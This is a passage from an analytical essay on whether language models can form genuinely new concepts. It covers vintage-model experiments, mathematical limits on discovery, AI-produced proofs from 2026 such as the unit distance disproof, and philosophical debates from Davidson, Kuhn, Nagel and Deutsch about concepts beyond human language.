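These counts probably understate the leakage, because the models also fail to recall most of the earlier events. On the looser count, TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the earlier events and 7 of the 1,168 later ones. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about 35 later events left some trace in its training text. The true number is probably higher, because a leaked event likely appears in fewer books than an earlier one and so is harder to recall.

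Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in library records. A journal's record may give the year the series began, so volumes published decades later can pass the filter. This error could undermine the Hassabis test, because the 1920 report of the eclipse measurements that supported Einstein's theory of relativity appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, which began in 1665. Leaking one such volume would affect the test more than many leaks about elections.

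Both models also read mostly or only English, while much of the physics that Einstein built on was in German. They are also weak by modern standards, though better than GPT-1900. In *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests of how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. This weakness is partly due to the quality of the text. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 per cent.

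They planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, in the summer of 2026. But in September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models. So nobody seems to have run the Hassabis test on a model that could be expected to understand the physics of 1911.

### A moving Earth

The change from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred universe is a convenient case, because it mostly rearranged existing concepts. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a very small model (110 million parameters) on 2,851 general books, after removing passages about astronomy. A second version was trained further on astronomy from before Copernicus, including works by Ptolemy and Aristotle. Each version completed 112 sentence openings, such as "When the wandering stars appear at times to go backward",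 15 times each. A modern Claude model labelled the 1,680 results.

Some completions mentioned a moving Earth, but they were more common from the version without astronomy (8.3 per cent) than from the version with it (5.7 per cent). One would expect the opposite if the models had been working out the Sun-centred system from old astronomy. The general books included fairly recent ones, so phrases about a turning Earth may well have survived the filter. The idea was also known to ancient astronomers, since Ptolemy argued at some length against a rotating Earth, and Aristotle reported that the Pythagoreans believed the Earth moved.

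The grading was also deliberately lenient, because such small models rarely write coherent text. One completion that the judge labelled Sun-centred contains the phrase "the whole earth moves on its axis" in a muddled passage about Saturn and Jupiter, but an Earth that turns on its axis could still be at the centre of everything. To redefine "planet" as Copernicus did, a model would have to count the Earth as a planet, stop counting the Sun as one, and use the new grouping to explain why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards. De Bernardis found no model that did this, and does not claim that the models reasoned their way to a Sun-centred system.

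In a second experiment, De Bernardis gave similar astronomical training to Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model that already knew about Copernicus. Earth-centred answers rose from 8.2 to 15.9 per cent. This looks like a change of mind about the heavens, but De Bernardis separated two things that could have caused it:

*share of Earth-centred answers ≈ share of answers in premodern terms × share of those that are Earth-centred*

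The first factor rose from 31 to 65 per cent, while the second stayed at about 24 per cent. The model had simply started using the terms of medieval astronomy more often. A modern language model has learned several frameworks from different periods, and switching from one to another is easily mistaken for replacing one.

A shortage of old books need not limit experiments of this kind forever. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) removed a single topic, such as vaccination or dental hygiene, from modern text. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters from scratch on what remained, and made models of 7 billion parameters largely forget a topic through further training without it. When asked about the missing topic, these models gave ideas that scored as more novel and more useful than those of comparable models without the gap. The scores don't show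 that the models formed new concepts, since a novel idea for cleaning teeth can consist entirely of familiar ones. But researchers could use the method to remove a concept from a much more capable model's knowledge, then test whether the model can rediscover it.

### Is text alone enough?

Some researchers expect that even a large vintage model would fail. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by generalising from many observations, because there were hardly any relevant ones, or by deduction, because the theory's basic assumptions were the starting points for deduction. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have made a different kind of inference, a leap to an explanation that nobody had considered, and holds that language models lack any mechanism for this.

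The historical part of this argument is convincing. The conclusion about language models depends on the premise that a network trained on statistical patterns can only reason by generalising from many examples. But training by prediction can produce other methods, as Claude's unusual way of adding suggests. Even plentiful data doesn't guarantee the right concept. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system.

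Two papers from 2026 try to state the limits of text mathematically. The first, by Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, describes a model's knowledge by three things: the date of its latest training text, the range of examples in that text, and the statistical patterns it learned from them. A task lies beyond the model's "novelty horizon", meaning that the model cannot do it reliably, if at least one of these conditions holds:

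1. The answer lies outside the *convex hull* of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For the numbers 2 and 10, it is everything from 2 to 10.
2. The task requires causal reasoning that the learned patterns do not contain.
3. The task concerns a theory, event or result that first became available after the latest training text.

The key step is from the first condition to failure. Kimuya and colleagues justify it by calling the model a "statistical interpolator" that cannot go beyond its data, but this assumes what they need to show. The step also conflicts with the geometry of many networks, which rescale their internal lists of numbers to a fixed length and so place every example on the surface of a sphere. An average of different points on a sphere always lies inside it, so every new point would fall outside the convex hull, including the points for ordinary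 sentences that the model handles well.

Under the third condition, any model would fail the Hassabis test by definition, because general relativity appeared after 1911. By the same standard, no language model could reliably find a new theorem.

The experiment by Kimuya and colleagues supports a narrower claim. They asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write a program to generate imitation measurements of a short circuit containing diodes, and compared the output with measurements from a real circuit. Real voltage and current readings each have their own measurement errors, so they never fit Ohm's law exactly. The mismatch was about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms in the laboratory data but about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the imitation data, which is the size of a computer's rounding error. Giving the model a detailed description of the procedure did not make its data realistic either. This is a good reason not to accept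 invented measurements as real, but a physicist who had never touched the circuit might also get the noise wrong. Kimuya and colleagues list ways across the horizon, including physical simulators and continuous learning from new experimental results, so their claim is about a model that only predicts text from a fixed collection.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give a more careful argument, with proofs. It starts from *monofacts*, statements that occur exactly once in the training text:

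*monofact rate = number of statements that occur exactly once ÷ number of documents*

If 1,000 documents each contain one statement, and 200 of those statements occur only once, the rate is 0.2. By a standard statistical estimate, about a fifth of further documents from the same source would contain a new statement.

Most possible new statements are false, so Uzunoglu and colleagues define a *frontier* of plausible ones. The probability that a frontier statement is true, given the training text, lies between a lower limit α and an upper limit β, both strictly between 0 and 1. A model that proposes frontier statements will therefore produce falsehoods along with discoveries, in about equal numbers if each proposal is as likely to be true as false.

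The key step uses *calibration*, which here means that the probabilities a model gives to groups of statements match how often those statements occur in the source of the training text. A well-calibrated model produces unseen statements about as often as new documents would contain them, and the monofact rate estimates how often that is. At most a fraction β of what it proposes on the frontier will be true. Leaving out small corrections for sampling, the probability that a given output is a discovery has a ceiling and a floor:

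*discovery ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error)*

*discovery ≥ α × (1 − wasted share) × (monofact rate − calibration error)*

The wasted share is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If the monofact rate is 0.2, the calibration error is 0.02, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and the wasted share is one half, between about 1 and 11 per cent of outputs would be discoveries.

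Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training models on sets of chemical formulas and DNA changes with different monofact rates. They counted an output as a discovery if it exactly matched a target that had become available only after the model's original training text ended. Higher monofact rates consistently led to more discoveries, though the effect weakened when repeated training made calibration worse. These results count against reading Kimuya's third condition as an absolute barrier. But the experiment does not test the higher grades of revision, because a new formula made of known chemical elements is a new belief in the old vocabulary.

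The theorems do not cover those grades well either. They assume a fixed, finite set of possible statements, much as Fodor's argument assumed a fixed set of hypotheses. If the set already includes statements in a future theory's terms, the theorems do not explain how a learner becomes able to represent them, and if it does not, the theorems do not apply to those statements.

The bounds also depend on the learner getting nothing but the training text. Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more common than they were in human writing, which can greatly increase the calibration error. Once that error is large enough, the monofact rate no longer sets a useful ceiling. In addition, α and β describe how likely statements are to be true *given the training text*, so an experiment or a mechanical check of a proof can change them. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 statements, 10 of which are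 true, and a reliable checker confirms those 10 and rejects the rest. The model has still produced 99 falsehoods for every discovery, but someone who reads only the confirmed statements sees no falsehoods.

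## Whether the mathematical discoveries of 2026 contain new concepts

A proof assistant such as Lean can reliably check mathematics. It accepts a fully written-out proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Developers can therefore use it for reinforcement learning, in which a model proposes proofs and training reinforces those that pass.

Under the training rule in *DeepSeek-R1*, a single success among 16 attempts has an advantage of about 3.9, more than twice that of each success when 4 attempts pass, so training pushes hardest towards a rare idea that works. But if no attempt passes, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model has to produce a success before training can reinforce it, and its early attempts come from what it learned by predicting human text. Over many rounds, it can move far from that starting point.

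A proof can pass the checker regardless of whose concepts it uses. A new definition earns no credit unless it helps to finish a proof, so this training can produce new concepts but doesn't reward them directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which writes its proofs in Lean, settled nine problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) in *On hope*. Other models write ordinary mathematical prose, which people or programs check afterwards.

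The strict test in the table of grades is too strict for mathematics. Lean accepts a new term only with a definition in earlier terms, so by that test nothing in a formal proof is more than a new defined term. But a defined term can change how mathematicians classify things. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but this fails among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). In 1871 Richard Dedekind fixed this by defining *ideals*, which are certain infinite sets of numbers, and treating some of them as the primes. Anyone can spell out this definition in the old vocabulary, yet it changed what counts as a prime, and number theorists have classified things differently ever since. A definition in a machine's proof could also change how mathematicians classify things.

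### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly 1 apart. The corners of a unit square give 4 such pairs, and two equilateral triangles joined along a side give 5. For large numbers of points, Erdős used a fine square grid. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, then moving 5 places along, or 3 along and 4 up, covers a distance of exactly 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting all directions, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1. Well-chosen finer grids give more, and the number of pairs grows like

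*n^(1 + c/log log n)*

where *c* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement escapes this: for any fixed exponent above 1, even 1.001, *n*^1.001 eventually exceeds the number of pairs.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians published a shorter proof that they had checked themselves, with their reflections on it, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

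The proof treats grid points as complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. A step of length 1 is a number such as (3 + 4*i*)/5, which equals (2 + *i*)/(2 − *i*). This step exists because 5, a prime among the whole numbers, splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) when factors can include *i*. There are more such steps when more primes split this way.

Algebraic number theory studies larger systems of this kind, called number fields. A field's *degree* is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its members, which is 2 for numbers of the form *a* + *bi*. In a suitable field of degree 2*f*, a single prime splits into 2*f* factors. These form *f* pairs like (2 + *i*) and (2 − *i*), and each pair offers a separate choice in building a step, so the number of steps multiplies every time *f* increases. Suppose a set has *A^f* points and, after allowing for steps that lead out of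 the set, an average of *B^f* steps from each point. Since this counts every pair twice,

*pairs = ½ × A^f × B^f = ½ × (number of points)^(1 + log B ÷ log A)*

If *A* were 100 and *B* were 2, the exponent would stay at about 1.15 no matter how large *f* became. An exponent that exceeds 1 by any fixed amount contradicts Erdős's conjecture.

In most sequences of fields, a quantity called the discriminant grows too fast as the degree rises and cancels the gain. But number theorists already knew that it grows slowly enough in sequences called infinite class field towers, which come from work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s. Later researchers showed how to make chosen primes split all the way up a tower, and used towers to construct error-correcting codes and sphere packings. The model applied these results to a question in plane geometry.

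In the shortened proof, *B* is barely above 1 and *A* is enormous, so the exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The excess over 1 contributes a factor of 2 only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014, which gives the same factor at roughly 3 × 10²¹ points. Aaronson mentions a later claim of 1.034.

Sawin also explains why people had missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one other field and take more and more points from it. Every choice of field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of fields. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but that seemed frightening to attempt and often doesn't work.

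The mathematicians disagree somewhat about how original the proof is. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid, and notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. Arul Shankar describes the proof as very "human", but also says that current models can have original, ingenious ideas.

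To make such judgments more precise, Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, with surprising hints counting for more. For the OpenAI solution, the list might begin with looking for a counterexample and later include using fields of growing degree with primes of limited size. Gowers thinks the whole list would be fairly short. He guesses that it would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which brought unexpected tools into the subject. Tsimerman warns that it is easy to underestimate a hint in hindsight. But *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how a second system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, later arrived at the central structure of the OpenAI solution after 15 rounds of exploration with no internet access.

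On the scale of revision, the disproof is a new belief, which the model reached by combining existing ideas. The model's written reasoning stayed within the language of number theory ("Number fields deserve a closer look"), and the proof relies on concepts people had formed long before, such as Dedekind's ideals.

### A strange code

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is more likely to contain a new concept. In a unique game, each item gets one of *k* colours. Each rule links two items and, for each colour of either item, allows exactly one colour of the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because the colour of one item determines the colours of everything linked to it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that if the best colouring obeys only almost all the rules, say 99 per cent, then with enough colours it is NP-hard to find one that obeys even 1 per cent.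 NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, along with a version checked in Lean. That evening the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, texted her husband that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

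A code here is a way of writing an item's colour as a long string, so that a program can detect most errors by reading a few places. The standard *long code* records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the colour. Three colours allow 8 such questions, and 20 colours allow over a million. A noise test compares the answers to slightly different questions. Moshkovitz reported that the new code was a recursive construction, different from the long code and the known shorter ones, and called it "some alien craziness".

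This is strong testimony, because few people know the existing codes better. But it is a first impression of a paper that Moshkovitz found almost impossible to read without an AI model's help. To tell her what the test guarantees, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

The code is a new defined term. Whether it is also a new concept in the fuller sense depends on what else it applies to, because a concept groups things, and so far the code is one object built for one proof. If the same recursion gives useful codes for other problems, codes of this kind will become a category that people can recognise and reason with. The long code became a standard tool in this way.

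### An object that could not exist

The discovery of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere sounds more like a conceptual upheaval than almost any other result of 2026. To give a surface a complex structure, mathematicians divide it into pieces and label the points of each piece with lists of complex numbers, so that the labels fit together smoothly where the pieces overlap. The ordinary sphere has such a structure. By 1951 mathematicians had ruled out every other dimension except six, and an influential 1996 paper asserted that six was impossible too. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a column in *Quanta Magazine*, that Levent Alpöge announced in August 2026 that he had found, with Claude, a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI has formally proved a version of the statement.

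The object contradicts a published claim but fits the existing definition exactly. Unlike the platypus, it did not force anyone to revise a classification, because geometers had already had the relevant concept since at least 1947, when Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a complex structure. So this too is a new belief rather than a new concept. New categories may still follow. Phillip Engel, who wrote a clearer account of the construction, expects that generalising it will produce a "little bit of a zoo".

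### Counting solved problems

Three cases might not be typical. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. In the previous six months, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of 372 results (21 per cent) were counterexamples.

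The share matters because Gowers distinguished in May between disproofs and proofs. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved Erdős's conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Since then, models have mostly produced proofs.

A proof doesn't need a new concept either. One of the largest results in the October release concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced. The model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, about six weeks before Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that the paper contains a new sieve, a method for counting primes by elimination, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

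Counting solved problems is also a poor way to look for new concepts. djbinder's list includes only problems that people had already stated and written about, so every entry is a question in human terms. A model could resolve all 100 without forming a new concept, and any useful concepts it did form might not change the count.

### New combinations or unnamed concepts

One reading of these results is that the models combine existing ideas from different fields to answer questions that people posed. Bloom's account of the unit distance proof supports this reading. To find the proof, a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with unpromising number fields, and know class field theory well. Few people would do all four, but a model with broad knowledge can, because it can keep working on unpromising approaches for a long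 time.

On the other reading, some constructions are new concepts that the papers neither name nor explain. Yuen (2026) gives an example from his own field in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. Two players who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate play many copies of a game at once. In 2016 Yuen proved a limit on their chance of winning every copy, and in summer 2026 an OpenAI model proved the much stronger limit that he had left open. The model's proof starts from Yuen's work and adds tricks that specialists in other areas probably know. But it doesn't explain its central step, and Yuen could not tell why anyone would have thought of that step or what else it could be used to prove.

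An unexplained step that works could come from an unnamed machine concept that picks out promising constructions, or from a long search whose failures the paper leaves out. Carey's standard for children would help to tell these explanations apart, because a real concept should guide the model in the same way across many different problems. Nobody seems to have compared the October proofs to look for this consistency.

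At present the combination reading has better support, since it fits the proof that mathematicians have studied most closely. The proofs that seem alien were new to their readers and often badly written, and they may seem less strange as people work through them. But people understand a proof partly by rewriting it in their own concepts. The shortened unit distance proof, for instance, uses a simpler choice of primes than the model's. A rewritten proof will therefore tend to look familiar even if the original used an unfamiliar idea.

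### Definitions and theorems

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) argues that proving theorems was never the core of mathematics. His main example is his own theorem in Garside theory, a specialised branch of algebra. He knew it was true as soon as he thought of it, and the proof took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that something like it should hold, and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. To do this, he replaced Garside theory's original axioms with slightly more general ones, which counts as redrawing a boundary in the terms of the grades. The new definitions later appeared in a 700-page book, and Bessis used one of them to solve a well-known conjecture.

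Bessis thinks mathematicians credit whoever proves the theorem and give almost no credit to whoever finds the right definition. If so, the results of 2026 show great strength at proving theorems, the part of mathematics that is easiest to reward, both in a career and in training a model. Leech and colleagues report that one model's proof from October even avoids the need for a definition that mathematicians had sought. The proof shows that no algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had tried to prove this by defining the whole numbers within the fractions using a particular kind of formula.

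Bessis's example also supports the opposite view, since he needed a new definition to solve the conjecture. A system that proves hard enough theorems may have to form new concepts to do so, and some of the October proofs may contain definitions as valuable as his. Gowers guesses that AI will soon also be good at building theories and formulating definitions.

No definition from an AI proof seems to have entered mathematicians' common vocabulary by early December 2026, but they have adopted a method from one. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had conjectured that, for any set of *n* real numbers, either the sums or the products of its pairs must include nearly *n*² different values. Within days of the unit distance result, Sawin and others refuted this with a construction directly inspired by that result. People did almost all of the work, according to Aaronson, so they had learned something from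 the model's proof that they could use elsewhere.

Definitions usually spread more slowly, and Bessis's took years to reach a book. Aaronson expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers once they understood them. Terence Tao is less hopeful. In posts quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he warns that harvesting solutions in bulk leaves fields less fertile, because it cuts short the work that normally follows a solution. The lack of adopted definitions may therefore have as much to do with how companies release proofs as with what the proofs contain. A more direct test would be to ask a model for definitions instead of answers, and see whether mathematicians later use them on problems the model was never given.

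## Whether a concept could lie beyond human language

Suppose a model gives mathematicians a definition that none of them ever manages to use. The concept may be *untranslatable*, meaning no phrase in current human language expresses it. It may be *unlearnable*, meaning no amount of teaching would give people the concept. Or it may be *impractical*, meaning people could learn it, but only with more time or memory than they have.

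People can easily confuse concepts they have no words for, or that would take too long to state in full, with concepts they could never learn. Only an unlearnable concept would stay out of reach however long people tried. A child with a single notion of heaviness has no words for density, but most children learn about density at school. *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (Hofweber 2018) gives an extreme example of something that would take too long to state: the distances between every pair of the roughly 10²⁴ grains of sand on Earth. Anyone can state one of these distances, but there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ of them, too many to state in a lifetime.

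### Davidson's argument against alien schemes

Philosophers call a system of categories for sorting experience a *conceptual scheme*. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of a scheme wholly alien to our own.

1. To have a conceptual scheme is to have a language, and two people's schemes differ only if nobody can translate between their languages.
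2. A wholly alien scheme would therefore be a language of which we could translate no significant part.
3. To count it as a language at all, we would need some other sign, such as that it organises the world or that its sentences fit the evidence.
4. Organising requires separate things to organise, and if a language sorts the same things as ours, we can translate much of it.
5. Sentences that fit all possible evidence are simply true.
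6. We have no grasp of what it is for foreign sentences to be true apart from translating them.
7. So neither sign would let us recognise a language that we cannot translate, and the idea of a wholly alien scheme makes no sense.

Davidson illustrates the point about organising with a closet. Someone told to organise the closet itself, but not the shoes and shirts in it, would not know what to do. The point about truth comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that statement translates the German. Davidson thinks we understand truth in a foreign language through pairings like this.

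Davidson treats partial failures of translation separately. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl, which is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. The friend probably saw the mast correctly and uses the word "yawl" differently. We need to know what people believe to work out what they mean, and vice versa. Davidson therefore starts from the *principle of charity*, by which we initially assume that speakers are right about most things. We can then identify differences because we agree on so much else, but no evidence can force us to call a given difference one of concepts rather than beliefs.

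Even if all of this is right, it rules out very little that matters for language models. Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally, because we can locate the gap by translating what surrounds it. A model that writes good English but has a few concepts that English lacks would be such a case. The principle of charity can also favour attributing a different concept over a mistaken belief. An astronomer who keeps calling the Sun a planet, but predicts its position well, is probably using "planet" in Ptolemy's sense.

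### Recognising a language without translating it

Davidson holds that whatever we can't translate is not a language, but admits that this needs an argument. He argues that speakers need many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and that we can hardly attribute these to people unless we can translate their words.

Archaeologists have recognised Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, as writing for over a century, although nobody can read most of it. This doesn't refute Davidson, because archaeologists assume that someone who knew the language could translate it. A better test would be a message that visibly changes what its receiver can do. For example, one AI system might study a new material and send a long string of symbols to another, which has never encountered the material but then uses it to build a working device. If changing one part of the string changed one part of the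 device in a regular way, researchers would have good evidence that the string describes the material, whether or not anyone could ever translate it.

Davidson could reply that DNA also carries information with regular effects but is not a language. He could also say that once the researchers know which part of the device each piece of the message affects, they have translated a little of it. Both replies have some force. But the first makes the dispute partly about the word "language", and a machine's grouping could matter a great deal to people even if its messages did not count as speech. The second shows only that we would need to translate a little, while his argument requires that we could translate a significant part.

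Davidson considers a case in which we might be able to translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were really translating. The same sort of test would help here: we could give them a Plutonian manual and see whether what they build from it works.

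The principle of charity is also less secure for interpreting scientific theories than for interpreting talk about boats. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, points out that most past scientific theories turned out to be false, so an interpreter has no good reason to assume that a theory is mostly true. The interpreter need only assume that its supporters are rational and respond to the evidence they have. This matters even more with a machine that knows more than its interpreters. If they always read its statements as agreeing with their own beliefs, they will misread it wherever it correctly disagrees with them.

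### Bilinguals and translators

Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called some successive theories *incommensurable*. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) says this means that nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Hilary Putnam thought it incoherent to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Davidson similarly remarks that Kuhn describes the science before a revolution very well in the language that came after it.

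Kuhn's answer is that learning a language is different from translating it. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he defines translation as replacing each string of words with another by fixed rules, without turning truths into falsehoods. This can fail even for simple sentences, such as "the cat sat on the mat", an example Kuhn borrows. French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where the English one is. A French speaker can still learn what "mat" means. *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) recounts that in the late 1960s and the 1970s Kuhn wrote of scientists on either side of a revolution becoming translators. By 1990 he was saying that they become bilinguals instead.

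Kuhn's fullest example is how students learn the word "force" in Newton's sense. Children and followers of Aristotle think that a thrown stone needs a force to keep it moving but a falling stone or a spinning top does not. For Newton, all three involve forces, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed involves none. Nobody on Earth sees a perfect example of such motion, though Kuhn remembered a teacher coming close by sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass. Students learn "force" and "mass" together with the laws that connect them, by studying many examples and with almost no help from definitions. Two students may learn from quite different examples and still understand each other perfectly.

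Sankey explains why it is coherent to say that someone understands a language they cannot translate. Translation is a relation between two languages, but understanding is a relation between a person and one language, so children can learn their first language without having another to translate it into. He also grants that people can extend a natural language without limit. Once English speakers adopt a foreign term, they can say in English what they could not say before. A concept is therefore untranslatable only into a language as it stands at a particular time.

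A drawback of becoming bilingual is that the speaker must always remember which community they are talking to. "The Sun is a planet" is true in one vocabulary and false in the other, and a listener who mixes them up will draw wrong conclusions. People who learn a model's new sense of an old word risk the same confusion.

Kuhn assumed that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, understand anything said in another. This is plausible for the cases he studied, but they all involved human languages, and humans learn in much the same way.

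### The case for permanent limits

*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) examines an analogy that the American philosopher Thomas Nagel used to defend the view that human understanding has permanent limits. Nagel imagines people who never develop mentally past the age of nine. They cannot grasp some of the mathematics that other adults grasp, and no teacher could change this. He then imagines beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above those people's. He sees no reason why such beings could not understand truths that we never could.

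Edward thinks this explains why limits seem plausible but doesn't answer philosophers who think they have strong reasons to deny them. He adds his own example of a child who knows the rules of chess, sees a player resign and asks why. The players show the child on the board how the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, but the child never manages to follow an explanation this long. The child has every concept needed, because the explanation uses only pieces, moves and checkmate. So people might be unable to understand a machine's explanation even if they had every concept in it.

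Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that one such limit keeps us from explaining consciousness. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce a concept of that property. We know consciousness by looking inward and the brain by observing it, and neither method shows us both. McGinn thinks that theories built to explain what we observe in the brain will only add more physical concepts, so we may never form a concept of whatever property connects the brain to consciousness. This last step is doubtful, because theories have often introduced concepts quite unlike anything observed, such as the quantum state of an electron. Hofweber also notes that it is unclear whether McGinn means a limit on what we can represent or on what we can understand.

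Hofweber proposes a test for a truth that is beyond us in principle: a being that grasps it and has mastered our language still could not communicate it to us. A truth we cannot state only because we lack a name for some object would not meet this test, because the being could tell us its name for the object and we could then use it. Perhaps the same holds for a property we have no name for. A missing *form* of thought would be more serious. "The bridge fell because the bolts rusted" does more than ascribe a property to a thing, since "because" joins two complete statements. If some facts need a kind of connection that human thought lacks, a new name would not supply it.

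Language models have already mastered our language, as this test requires, so people could try something like it on them. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because a model with poor access to its own workings may fail to explain a concept that people could easily learn from someone else. Claude, for example, described the school method of addition when its network had used a different one.

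We might not notice if some concepts lay beyond our language. Hofweber compares us to whole numbers that can only add, subtract and multiply. Their calculations always give another whole number, so they have no reason to suspect that fractions exist, although there are infinitely many between any two of them. If they could divide, they would reach every fraction, and even finding ½ alone would lead them to many others.

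The comparison also suggests how a thinker might get past such a limit, though Hofweber does not draw this conclusion. Mathematicians define fractions using whole numbers. They write ½ as the pair (1, 2), and treat (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) as the same fraction when *a* × *d* = *b* × *c*. The numbers in Hofweber's story can't do this, because he gives them a language with no way of making general statements. A thinker with a few more ways of combining ideas may be able to understand something that seems closed off to one with fewer.

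### The case against

The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that any other being can. Like Rule and Piantadosi, he starts from the universality of computation. If understanding is a kind of computation, a human brain with enough time and memory could understand whatever an alien or a machine understands. Technology can supply more memory and speed, so Deutsch thinks people can learn anything intelligible, though much of it may require more of both than we have now. He sees little difference between believing that part of the world is forever beyond our explanations and believing in the supernatural.

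The weak point is the step from carrying out a computation to understanding its result. With enough paper and patience, Edward's child could carry out every step of a chess program by hand and announce the winning move without learning why it wins. Deutsch would agree that following rules is not the same as understanding, since he thinks that people understand something by creating explanations of it. The universality of computers is therefore not enough to show that people can understand everything. The human way of creating explanations must also be able to reach every explanation, which Nagel doubts.

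They also disagree about who counts as "we". For Deutsch, a person with a greatly enlarged memory is still a person. Edward reads Nagel as counting only people whose mental powers are not dramatically greater or smaller than his own, so someone whose mind had to be dramatically improved to grasp a truth would no longer be one of "us". Much of the disagreement disappears once this is clear, because both could accept that unaided people will never understand some things that improved people could.

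Hofweber also ends up rejecting limits after making the case for them. Hofweber reads "Everything can be said" as summing up all its instances in our own language: that snow is white can be said, that grass is green can be said, and so on. On this reading, the sentence doesn't compare what we can say with facts that exist independently of us, though it seems to. Since every instance is true, Hofweber concludes that nothing is unsayable.

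But an English speaker in 1700 could apparently have made the same argument and wrongly concluded that English already had every concept anyone would ever need. Nobody then could say that genes consist of DNA. Hofweber also allows speakers unlimited time and memory, so his conclusion doesn't show that people could learn concepts that require more time or memory than they have.

Neither side has a decisive argument. The analogy with nine-year-olds makes it reasonable to expect some limit, but doesn't show where the limit is or whether anything a language model has found lies beyond it.

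### Could AI systems have alien contents?

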